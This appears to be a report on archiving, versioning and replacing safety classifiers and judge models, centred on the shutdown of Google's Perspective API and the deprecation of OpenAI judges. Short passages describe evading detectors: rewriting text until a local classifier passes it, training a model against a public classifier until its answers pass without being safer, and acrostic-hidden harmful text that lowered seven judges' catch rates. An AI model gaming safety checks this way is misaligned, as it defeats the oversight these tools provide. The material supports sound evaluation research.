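An owner can change licences between versions. Google's Gemma 4 is licensed under Apache 2.0, as Keeman and Keeman note, but ShieldGemma remains under the older terms because Google built it from earlier Gemma models. A tester should therefore read the licence for the exact version.

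The Hugging Face account project-free-llama already hosts a copy of Meta's classifier, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, with its documentation. Copies like this make a tool harder to lose, but testers also need to check them in case someone has altered the weights. The usual method is to compare the files' hashes, short codes computed from their contents, with those of Meta's originals. This only works if somebody recorded the original hashes while Meta's page was still up.

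### The case for keeping tools and test material closed

Owners have serious reasons for some of these restrictions. Someone who can run a detector on their own hardware can keep rewriting a message until it passes, without the owner seeing the failed attempts. The owner of a hosted endpoint can at least see those attempts and block the account.

François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, accept that this worry is legitimate. They reply that long experience in computer security shows attackers tend to find hidden weaknesses anyway, so several layers of protection are safer. This argument is stronger for publishing error rates than for releasing weights, because knowing how many images a classifier misses gives an abuser little help in disguising a particular image, while having a copy of the classifier helps a great deal.

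Evasion is a smaller problem in a safety test, because the tested model's answers aren't normally designed to fool the scorer. A developer could still train a model against a public classifier until its answers pass without being safer. Openness also helps people find weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Yang and colleagues hid harmful text in acrostics, spelling it out with the first character of each line, and all seven judges caught fewer of the unsafe answers. The experiment was possible because they had access to all seven judges.

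A separate argument for keeping test prompts private is that developers train models on text from the public web, and a model that has already seen the prompts may have learned to answer only those. Yang and colleagues published their prompts, so developers may train later models on them. Yang and colleagues withheld the templates that generated the disguised versions, and could use them to write new ones.

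This argument is much weaker for the instructions given to a judge. Developers could use them to tailor a model's answers to get favorable labels, but readers need them to tell whether a label reflects a sensible rule or a badly worded one. Testers can usually publish the judge's instructions and hold back some of the prompts.

The law leaves less choice over child abuse images, since possessing them is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues describe two ways to build a detector for images that nobody has identified before. One is to train it on confirmed abuse images, which requires a partner such as NCMEC that can lawfully hold them. The other is to combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids the illegal training material but can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

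The same law prevents most outsiders from measuring a detector's sensitivity, because they could not lawfully possess the known abuse images that the test requires. OpenAI also tells users of its moderation endpoint never to submit known abuse material.

### What outsiders can't check

As a result, buyers had to trust the seller for years. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images. They report that two of these, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, account for most of the use that platforms disclose. They found no standard documentation of how well any of the classifiers worked. Part of the reason is commercial and unrelated to protecting children, since no company wants to publish imperfect figures before its competitors do.

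In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and where it fails, for its image classifier. ROOST calls it the first for this kind of tool. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight its finding that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Since other developers publish no such card, nobody outside those companies knows whether their tools do better or worse.

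The figures are OpenAI's own, and outsiders have not repeated the measurement, but OpenAI is unlikely to have invented a 23-point gap that makes its own product look bad. Some of the praise for the card comes from people with a stake in it. Camille François, who co-wrote both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop.

An accurate figure can still mislead a buyer who doesn't know what was in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it flags 901, 900 of them correctly. On a million ordinary uploads, ten of which show abuse, it flags about 1,009, only nine of them correctly. OpenAI's card warns about this difference, according to ROOST, and states that the company has not tested the classifier on video.

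On 10 November 2026 ROOST announced an independent study of how accurately tools detect child sexual abuse material, led by Rebecca Portnoff, its first Scientific Fellow. Her team will look for gaps in what the tools catch and write a practical guide to evaluating them. The team had published no findings by early December, so OpenAI's card remains the best public evidence, though it covers only one product.

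François and colleagues propose a way to check such tools without sharing the images. A body legally allowed to hold them, such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, would keep a verified test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their models, and the server would return only scores, broken down by type of image and group of children. The British government set a partial precedent when it funded five prototype tools for protecting children on encrypted services and brought in outside evaluators. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes the evaluators' work as the first independent public evaluation of its kind, to the centre's knowledge.

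A closed server could also help with ordinary safety tests. Yang and colleagues could keep their panel's instructions private and still let others submit new answers for labelling. But somebody would have to run the server for as long as people relied on it, and if they stopped, the judge would no longer be available.

### What a saved copy keeps alive

Open weights appear to solve this problem, and the judge model aipsy-judge-1.0 illustrates how far they do. Keido Labs, a small company that paid for the work itself, released it in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license. The model grades how chatbots treat people in distress, giving six scores from 0 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and crisis handling, and a yes-or-no crisis flag.

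Keeman and Keeman built their own judge because they did not trust the commercial ones they had tried. Gemini, for example, gave full marks to a reply that offered no emergency resources to a user who was holding blades. They had three commercial judges score 3,000 messages and compared 173 of the results with a psychologist's ratings. They then combined the scores, giving the most weight on each quality to the judge that seemed most reliable. For empathy, Claude's score counted for 60%, GPT's for 25% and Gemini's for 15%. Finally, they trained Google's open Gemma 4 model to reproduce the combined scores.

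The finished judge flags 92% of the messages that the blended scores mark as crises. Its overall agreement with those scores rose from 0.64 before training to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that they designed the blended scores using one psychologist's opinions, and a study with several raters is still to come.

The classifier is well suited to archiving. Its file is about 27 gigabytes and runs on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory. It gives the same score each time if the settings and random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, stay the same. A reviewer in 2030 could rerun a 2026 test even if Keido Labs had closed.

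However, the copy has to be compressed the same way as the one the tester used. People often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. When Keeman and Keeman compressed theirs to about four bits per weight, the model cut off roughly 16% of its outputs partway through. At eight bits, 99.7% of outputs were clean. A tester who archives "aipsy-judge-1.0" without recording the compression could later get different results from what looks like the same tool.

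Old weights also need software that can still run them. In instructions reproduced by project-free-llama, Meta tells Llama Guard 4 users to install a special preview build of the library that runs the model. If that build disappears and later versions of the library drop support, the weights may not run even if they are perfectly preserved. Meta has also stopped offering Llama 3.1 70B through its usual download process and recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a replacement. The replacement is fine for building a chatbot but doesn't help a tester who needs the old model's labels.

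A frozen copy of a judge also has the same faults as the original. aipsy-judge-1.0 catches 49% of the replies that the blended scores counted as failures. On the safety of advice, it agrees with the target slightly less than the untrained Gemma did, and Keeman and Keeman recommend using that score only to pick out replies for human review. It also tends to mistake flattery for empathy, as do all three commercial judges. To correct this, someone has to produce new labels, which a saved copy can't supply. Similarly, every archived copy of Llama Guard 4 will continue to miss more unsafe answers in other languages than in English.

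Apache 2.0 lets anyone improve aipsy-judge, but an outsider would struggle to rebuild it. Keido Labs keeps the judge's intermediate versions and training logs private and doesn't promise to release the training scripts. Training took less than five hours on a single high-end processor, so recreating the roughly 2,767 training examples with their corrected scores would be harder than getting the computing power. An outsider would need the same versions of the three commercial judges, and once their owners retire them, nobody will be able to generate the same scores again. The outsider would also have to check whether each company's current terms allow customers to train a judge on its model's output.

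A group that loses its judge also cannot simply download another. Keeman and Keeman tried seven open models as judges without further training, and six failed. Some could not produce scores in the required format. Others gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, caught 1.8% of the failures.

Open weights therefore preserve a measurement well but do little to fund its improvement. A saved copy may be enough for a while if the test will be repeated on next year's models with the same prompts. For harms that change quickly, such as slurs or new scams, a saved copy gives users time to find another maintainer. An owner who wants a tool to survive without them should release the training data and scripts along with the weights, where the law allows.

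### Deciding whether to archive a tool

A tester can work through these questions before relying on a saved copy:

1. Can the tester download the weights? With a hosted endpoint, the most anyone can save is the answers, the scores, the settings and the date.
2. Does the licence cover this user, in this country, for this purpose? Save the licence and any use policy it links to, as they stood on the day of the download.
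3. May the tester give the copy to a reviewer? If so, store the required notices with the files. If not, record where a reviewer can apply for access.
4. Does the archive include the judge's instructions, the list of harm categories, the cutoff and the exact software, as well as the weights at the right compression?
5. Does the copy run with the internet disconnected, and does it give the same labels as before on a few hundred saved answers?
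6. May the tester lawfully store the test material? Child abuse images must stay with a body that has legal authority to hold them.
7. Could anyone retrain the tool? If the training data are private, set a date for checking its labels against human readers again.

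## Preparing for a classifier to change or shut down

Because Perspective is a hosted endpoint, its users can save only its output, and they have until 31 December 2026 to do so. Scores from 2020 and 2026 may not be comparable, because Google kept changing the model behind the API.

### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw released Perspective, a tool it had built with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, on 23 February 2017. The project grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* (2017) noted that some people criticised such efforts as censorship.

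Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to a Jigsaw press release (2021). The customers it mentions are publishers and platforms. An editor at the New York Times credited Perspective with helping the paper open about a third more articles to comments, and the gaming platform FACEIT reported a 20% drop in toxic messages. Research can only have been a small part of this traffic. At that rate, Perspective processed 5.9 million texts, the number Hartmann and colleagues later archived, in about 17 minutes.

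Researchers still came to depend on it. To find out how, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers, retrieved 397 candidates and read the passages that mentioned the tool. This is how the 241 papers they identified divide up, with what each kind of work loses when the API closes:

| Use of Perspective | Papers | What the closure takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for judging other classifiers | 83 | Comparisons on any new test set |
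| Testing language models | 61 | A rate for any new model on the old scale |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 | New points in a series over time |
| Filtering training data | 29 | The same filter for new text |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 | Further tests of its faults |

The true number is probably higher. Hartmann and colleagues could not obtain 57 papers and found 12 of the 241 only by following citations. Their count also excludes tests that companies ran but never published.

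People started using Perspective mostly for practical reasons. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, needed no text preparation, and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also documented the tool better than most commercial owners do, with model cards and advice on cutoffs, and gave researchers data. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition built on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Perspective also did better than academic hate-speech classifiers on real posts, although it performed poorly in absolute terms.

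The reasons for staying with Perspective were different. Once earlier papers had used it, researchers who switched to another classifier could no longer compare their new figures with the old ones, and every further paper made switching harder. Hartmann and colleagues blame the research community for continuing to use the tool after it knew about the faults. That seems fair to the field as a whole, but a single group that switched would have lost the ability to compare its results with earlier work while changing little for anyone else. A single group that pays for upkeep when the others don't is in much the same position.

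Some of those faults were serious. When researchers compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the best F1 score at any cutoff was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which Jigsaw's documentation did not mention. This limit hardly matters for the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, but Perspective would have missed an insult at the end of a long chatbot answer.

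### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective continually. Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew that a model can come to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic because abusers use them so often. To correct this, Jigsaw added harmless sentences containing those words to the training data. Each time this worked, comment moderators got a better tool, but it also changed the scale on which testers measured toxicity. Testers usually didn't know, since Perspective had no public version number and nobody could call an earlier version. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for announcements but warned that it could not cover every update.

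Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how scores from the Perspective API changed between 2020 and 2023. They took the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which came with scores from before September 2020, and rescored them with Perspective in February 2023. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Their figures don't cover changes to the API after February 2023.

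About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%.

Many of the new scores were plainly better. The old version had given 0.87 to a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new one gave it 0.01. The score for the opening of a sentence about developing an "IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Several of the texts whose scores rose contained obscene compound words that the old version had missed.

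Even though the new scores were better, mixing them with old ones made comparisons unreliable. HELM, which includes RealToxicityPrompts, scored each model's answers when the model joined and kept the result. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the fraction of toxic answers, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. One of Microsoft's models stayed at 9.6% but fell two places because others overtook it.

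The ranking makes the change look larger than it was. A drop of 1.7 percentage points moved text-curie-001 up twelve places because so many models had nearly the same score. The least toxic models barely moved, so the change would affect a reader looking for those models much less than one choosing between the 25th and the 33rd.

Copying scores from older papers caused the same problem. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared it with rival methods using scores from a 2021 paper. UDDIA's main toxicity score, the average score of the worst answer in 25 attempts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its answers months after publication. But UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the original paper, because the milder scoring also lowered the scores of the rivals' older answers.

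A single result can even mix classifier versions. Testers who use RealToxicityPrompts usually report separate figures for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many used the 2020 prompt labels but scored the models' answers with the current API. By the newer standard, thousands of the "toxic" prompts were harmless. Harmless prompts tend to provoke milder answers, so models looked less toxic than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well.

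### How Google is closing Perspective

Jigsaw emailed users around the start of January 2026 to tell them Perspective was closing. On 8 January a programmer, qixils (2026), quoted the email in *Add Perspective API*, a proposal to add Perspective to Killed by Google, a public list of discontinued Google products. Jigsaw confirmed on its website that it would handle requests for access or a higher quota until February 2026, which left about a month to ask. It would keep the service running until 31 December 2026 and offer no direct help with migration.

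Jigsaw's stated reasons are the fall in demand and its mission moving on to new challenges. In the notice, it calls Perspective a "helpful solution for publishers and platforms" and does not mention researchers, accuracy or cost.

A year is generous notice for a free service, but the earlier cut-off in February fixed how fast each group could score its data before the shutdown. Since then, groups with small quotas haven't been able to raise them, and groups without access can't get it. Hartmann and colleagues scored an average of about 63,000 records a day between 22 May and 28 August. At that pace, a group that began on 5 December could score around 1.6 million texts before the end of the year.

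Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the separate model versions for each language, the guidelines it gave to the people who labelled its training data, and the remaining score distributions. They also suggest that Jigsaw could pay for a transition or hand the project to a group able to maintain it. They say the release would cost very little, but that may be optimistic for the models, since Google's lawyers would have to establish who owns the comments used in training. Hartmann and colleagues limit part of their request to what "ownership permits". The labelling guidelines should be easier to publish, and would help outsiders determine whether Perspective over-flags African-American English because of the instructions, the labellers, or the texts they saw, which outsiders can't do at present.

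Jigsaw appears not to have replied in public by early December 2026, and it has not released the weights.

### Judge models have shutdown dates too

Testers who switch from Perspective to a commercial judge model get a named version, but it is available for less time. OpenAI puts a date in the names of most of its models, such as `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, and announces in advance when each will shut down. The dates below come from two editions of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. The last column measures time from the date in the model's name.

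| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Notice period | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-moderation | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 6 months | No date in name |
| gpt-4-0613 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 40 months |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 30 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 29 months |
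| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 25 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |

No judge in the table lasted four years, and the newer ones have mostly lasted less time than the older ones. A group that plans to repeat the same test every year until 2031 should assume it will lose its judge at least once, and probably more often.

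The text-moderation row shows that a version number or the word "stable" in a classifier's name does not guarantee that it will stay available. OpenAI offered that classifier, the predecessor of its current moderation endpoint, as `text-moderation-007`, `text-moderation-stable` and `text-moderation-latest`, and all three stopped working on the same day.

The notice period can also shrink. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, and OpenAI lists no such concern beside the dates. A user complained about the missing notice on the OpenAI Developer Forum on 30 October. When OpenAI (2026) removed both models from its ChatGPT app in February, it had written that the API would not change "at this time". A phrase like that is an early sign that a model may be retired, and a reason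 for testers to start archiving.

OpenAI's emails are not a complete guide either. Users in a forum thread, *Deprecation notice*, compared the April 2026 email with OpenAI's documentation. The email listed `gpt-4-turbo`, which is a pointer to a dated model, so readers had to guess whether the dated model would close too, which it did. The email also gave an October shutdown date for a model that had already stopped working in March.

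These closures affect published safety tests. Stored records from a safety benchmark at the Stanford AIMS Lab list `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` as the judge. Recording the exact version is good practice because it lets readers tell which model produced the labels. But that model has been unavailable through OpenAI's standard API since 23 October, so a different judge would have to label a new model's answers.

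The same check applies to larger collections. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) collected five safety benchmarks in *HELM Safety* and ran 24 language models on them. *AIR-Bench 2024* contains 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk from government regulations and company policies. The prompts in such collections don't expire, but the model that judges the responses may be shut down. Before adding a new model to an old leaderboard, a tester should search the code for the judge's name and look for it on the owner's shutdown list.

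For their survey of Perspective papers, Hartmann and colleagues sorted the papers by hand and used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to check their decisions. The model's answers matched theirs on 97.2% of decisions about which papers to include and 80.3% of decisions about how a paper used Perspective. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-mini on 11 December, after which nobody can repeat that check exactly. The loss is small because the researchers made the decisions themselves and published them.

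Some testers use a judge model through an intermediary, which can drop the model before its developer does. RWTH Aachen's *Default Model Update* (2026) announced on 19 March that the German university's own AI service would stop offering GPT-4o on 31 March. Its users had twelve days' notice, while OpenAI's direct customers get another nine and a half months with the model.

### Pinning the version and keeping the raw record

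Testers can first protect themselves by pinning the version, which means calling a fixed, named copy of the tool. With OpenAI's models, this means calling `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` instead of `gpt-4o`, because OpenAI can point the short name at a different model. With open weights, testers can record the hash of the downloaded files. With a tool like Perspective that offers no versions, the best substitute is to record the date and time of every request.

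Pinning a hosted model prevents silent changes but does nothing to delay its closure. The tester therefore also needs to keep enough material for somebody to grade the same answers again. For each answer, the record should contain:

- the model's complete answer, and the exact text that the classifier received if it was shorter
- the raw score or the judge's complete reply, and not only the final label
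- the cutoff that turned the score into a label
- the version name, the request settings, and the date and time
- any error, including answers that the classifier failed to score

The cutoff needs care because a paper and its code can differ. The RealToxicityPrompts paper defines a toxic text as one scoring 0.5 or more, but its code counts only texts scoring above 0.5. Pozzobon and colleagues found larger differences between that code and HELM's. Perspective returned a score for the whole text and separate scores for passages within it. RealToxicityPrompts used the whole-text score, while HELM used the first passage's score. HELM also counted repeated answers only once but still divided by the total number of answers, so if a model gave the same toxic answer five times, HELM recorded a toxic fraction of one in five. Two groups could both truthfully report "toxicity measured with Perspective"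 and get 100% and 20% from identical answers, and readers would need the saved answers and code to find out why.

HELM is nevertheless a good example of how to keep records. Stanford NLP (2024) hosts a public folder for a run that tested `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts. The files date from September 2024 and include the run's settings, the model's answers and a score for each answer. OpenAI has since shut that version down, so most people can't collect new answers from it, but a researcher with a better judge can still grade the saved ones.

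Testers should keep these files on storage they control. OpenAI used to run a platform called Evals, where customers could build tests and store the results. It announced the closure on 3 June 2026, made existing tests read-only on 31 October and set the shutdown for 30 November. Customers had just under six months to copy any tests they had stored only on the platform. OpenAI directs users to Promptfoo, the testing program it agreed to buy in March.

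It is already too late to collect some data. In October 2026 a user asked on OpenAI's forum whether anyone had kept outputs, logs or benchmark results from a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had withdrawn two years earlier, but nobody had answered a month later.

### Rescoring a fixed sample every month

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that if a benchmark keeps adding models, its owners should keep a control set, a fixed group of texts that they send to the classifier again with each new model. If the scores for these texts have changed, the owners should rescore every earlier model's answers. If they can't, they should mark the old results as outdated or remove them.

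Doing this every month, whether or not there is a new model to test, also dates any change to within a few weeks. The sample can be fairly small. If an update changes the label on a share *q* of all texts, the chance that a random sample of *n* texts includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Rescoring a sample of 300 texts gives a 95% chance of catching an update that changes one label in 100. The shift that Pozzobon and colleagues found in Perspective changed about one label in ten, so 30 texts would have given a similar chance of catching it. Comparing raw scores is more sensitive than comparing labels, because a text's score can move from 0.62 to 0.58 without changing its label.

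If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, any difference means that something has changed. Judge models' scores often vary a little between runs, so the tester should score the sample several times on the first day to measure that variation, then look for larger changes.

Counting the changes in each direction is also useful. If 15 of the 300 texts go from harmful to harmless and 15 go the other way, the harmful-answer rate stays the same even though one label in ten has changed. A tested model whose answers resemble one of those groups could get a very different score under the new version.

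The sample shows that a tool has changed, but human readers also have to label the texts to show whether it has improved. Someone who had labelled the sentence about the Indonesian football club as harmless would have known in 2023 that the change to Perspective corrected an error. Without human labels, a tester could have said only that the rate had dropped.

A random sample usually contains few texts in minor languages or about particular groups of people. If testers make claims about those languages or groups, they should draw a separate sample for each and keep its results apart, because mixing them in would make the simple calculation above invalid.

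### What to do once there is a closing date

The owner's announcement is not always the first sign of a shutdown, so testers should check for a shutdown date regularly. OpenAI now includes a `shutdown_date` for some models in the model list its API returns. A test can read that field each time it runs and warn the testers. For other tools, somebody has to check the website and the announcement list by hand, and can conveniently do so during the monthly rescoring.

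When a date for the change or shutdown is announced, a group should first complete the records behind its published results. If it saved the answers and their labels but not the scores, it should score the answers again while it can, and publish the new scores with their new date rather than presenting them as the originals. Next it should run the old classifier on a set of answers that people have labelled, so that it can later compare a replacement with the old classifier on the same texts. It can't produce those scores after the shutdown. The group can leave large collections that might be useful one day until last.

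The method Hartmann and colleagues used is a reasonable template for Perspective. They requested all six scores for every text, even though most studies had used only toxicity. They used the `doNotStore` setting to tell Google not to store the texts. They specified a text's language only if Perspective officially supported it, and otherwise let the API detect it. About 265,000 of their 6.2 million records failed, mostly in unsupported languages such as Turkish and Finnish. They published these failures along with the scores. A group that dropped such records without saying so could report a result for "all languages" that left some out.

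They advise registering the finished files as a dataset with its own version number, so that later researchers can specify exactly which scores they used. Pozzobon and colleagues could do their study, which rescored old answers, only because earlier researchers had released those answers or agreed to share them.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. It gives no price and refers customers to its sales team. This could make sense for a company halfway through a large test, but it only postpones the problem, and outsiders still couldn't check the results.

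Finally, users can ask the owner for the weights, as Hartmann and colleagues did. The request should go in early, name the versions wanted, list the labelling guidelines and training data as separate items so that the owner can agree to some of them, and propose an organisation to look after the files. A request for a retired moderation classifier is more likely to succeed than one for a retired general model. Google is leaving the business of supplying a toxicity score, so rivals would gain little from an old one, whereas competitors could still learn something about how OpenAI builds its models from the weights of GPT-4o. Users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, also asked for open weights before it closed in September 2026.

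Jigsaw's silence suggests that testers shouldn't count on a request like this. Making one takes a few hours, though, and the owner's staff are much easier to reach while the service is still running.

### What the archive of Perspective scores can and can't do

Hartmann and colleagues have published 5.9 million scored texts from 77 datasets. The largest dataset is CivilComments, with nearly two million online comments, followed by PolygloToxicityPrompts, with about 847,000 prompts in several languages. The archive also covers RealToxicityPrompts and the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests. Anyone may reuse the scores if they credit the source.

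The developer of a new classifier can run it on the texts scored in the archive and see where it disagrees with Perspective. Researchers can also compare the archive's new scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those published in 2020 to measure how far Perspective drifted over its last six years. Hartmann and colleagues have left that analysis to others.

Each entry in the archive has an identifier, the six scores and a time, but not the text, which the user has to fetch from the original dataset. Leaving out the texts respects the datasets' licences and limits the spread of abusive material. But some of the datasets consist of social media posts, so readers will lose access to the text behind some scores as platforms delete posts.

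The archive also cannot settle every dispute about an old result. It holds the scores that Perspective gave between May and August 2026, which may differ from those a 2019 study relied on. The model could also have changed during those 98 days. Without a version number, the recorded times are the only evidence of a change, and they would help only if someone noticed a sudden jump in the scores.

The archive's most important limit is that it can't score new text. If a developer releases a model in March 2027, a tester might want to know whether it is more toxic than one from 2023. The 2023 model may have a Perspective score, but the new model can't get one because Perspective will no longer be running. The tester would have to find the old model's answers and grade both sets with a different classifier.

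Someone could train a new classifier to imitate the archived scores, and with 5.9 million examples it might come close on ordinary comments. It would also reproduce Perspective's mistakes, including its treatment of dialect. It would be least reliable on text unlike anything in the archive, such as new slang or the long answers of recent chatbots, and after 31 December nobody will be able to check its scores for such text against Perspective's.

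## Replacing a classifier and keeping results comparable

A group that has used Perspective for years to measure the rate of harmful answers will publish its next rate using a different tool. If the rate goes from 12% to 17%, the tested models may have become worse, or the new tool may mark more answers as harmful. To tell which, the group has to choose a replacement carefully, measure its errors against human readers' judgments, and work out how its scores relate to Perspective's.

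### Screening the candidates

Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's failures to derive ten requirements for a successor. The table pairs each requirement with a question that a tester can often answer from a tool's documentation.

| Requirement | What the tool should offer | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that others can cite | Is there a version name or file hash to quote? |
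| Validity | A stated definition of what it measures, and where that stops applying | Does the definition cover chatbot answers, or only comments? |
| Context | Scores that take account of speaker, target and conversation | Can it read the prompt along with the answer? |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Did the owner publish the labellers' disagreements? |
| Languages | Separate results for each supported language | What are the error rates in the test's languages? |
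| Independence | Open source, with no tie to a vendor or to the models it grades | Did the tested model's developer make it, or train with it? |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules open to audit | Which of the three can outsiders see? |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with the people affected | Who wrote the definition? |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits and published repairs | Is there a public list of faults and fixes? |
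| Sustainability | Several funders, so that one can leave without ending the service | Who else pays? |

Seven of the ten apply to any measuring tool. Of the other three, context matters mainly for abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter where people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone choosing a scanner for malicious code can largely ignore these three.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid in this sense. Detoxify inherits Google's definition of toxicity from its training data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's endpoint meets neither criterion because its categories are fixed and the model behind its name can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma do better on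 context because the tester supplies the definition of harm as a written policy. But the definition then depends on whoever writes the policy, and people rarely track versions of such texts.

This verdict is based on documentation, as Hartmann and colleagues did not test the tools against their list. It is also a little harsh on the guard models, because a tester can make a test reproducible, whatever other users do, by saving the weights and the policy text and publishing a hash of each. Validity is harder for a tester to establish alone because it requires human labels.

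Since no tool passes everything, a tester has to decide which failures rule a tool out. A missing version number is a good reason to reject a tool for a long series of tests, because the tester can't fix that later. A single funder is a weaker reason if the tester can keep a copy of the tool.

### Circular evaluation

The independence requirement also rules out grading a model with the same classifier that filtered its training data (circular evaluation).

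Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences in one dialect and 2% of other harmless sentences. One developer uses it to filter training text, and the resulting model hardly ever writes in the dialect. A second developer skips the filter, and a tenth of its model's answers are in the dialect. Even if neither model produces anything harmful, the classifier will flag about 2% of the first model's answers and 3.8% of the second's, so the developer who used the faulty filter gets the better score.

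The circular use of Perspective went beyond filtering. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who used its scores as labels to train new classifiers and less toxic language models, then evaluated those systems with Perspective or with test sets it had labelled. Systems that had learned Perspective's errors therefore scored well.

A group replacing Perspective would do better to have people read the texts on which a candidate and Perspective disagree, and decide which tool was right, than to pick the tool whose scores agree best with Perspective's. The archive of old scores makes agreement easy to measure, but the tool that agrees best would probably be one trained on Google's data, with the same blind spots. Testers should also ask a model's developer which classifiers it used in training.

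### Measuring candidates against human readers

Tools that pass the screening still make different errors. In September 2026 Mu ran six published evaluators, programs that decide whether a model complied with a harmful request, on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from one model with the refusals removed, which leaves the harder cases. People labelled 73 of the 330 as harmful.

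The evaluator JADES agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It splits the harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the answer deals with each, and adds up the scores. StrongReject came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier came third. JailbreakBench, which asks a judge model for one overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

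On the second set, a program that called every answer harmless would be right 78% of the time, so accuracy makes all the classifiers look better than they are, including JailbreakBench at 85.5%. Mu's percentages imply that JailbreakBench caught 55 of the 73 harmful answers and wrongly marked 30 of the 257 harmless ones, while JADES caught 67 and wrongly marked 10. The harmful-answer rates would still have looked similar, at 25.8% for JailbreakBench and 23.3% for JADES, against 22.1% according to people, because JailbreakBench's misses and false alarms partly cancelled out. They would not cancel out on a safer model, which would give fewer harmful answers for JailbreakBench to miss.

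Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar, another of the six, counts an answer that provides any of the requested information, even if it is incomplete or fictional, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. If a model is asked for a fraudulent email and writes only a convincing subject line, JailbreakRadar should count it and JailMeter probably shouldn't. Mu counted partial successes as harmful in the human labels, so a group that cares only about complete instructions could get a different ranking.

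The JADES team also built the first dataset, which may have favoured JADES, but JADES also performed best on the second, which JailMeter's developers built. Both datasets are in English. Five of the six evaluators used the same uncensored language model, which Mu chose so that it would not refuse to read harmful text. A tester who runs JADES on an ordinary commercial model may get worse results.

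High published accuracy is therefore a reason to try a classifier, but it still needs to be checked on the answers it will score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges with high scores on ordinary data fell to near chance on answers from adversarial tests. One judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the test, while guessing would score 0.5.

Agreement between judge models also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judge models a chatbot's answers to two groups of questions. The first group concerned violence, crime and similar subjects, and the judges agreed fairly well on those answers. The second group asked for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers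 unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them.

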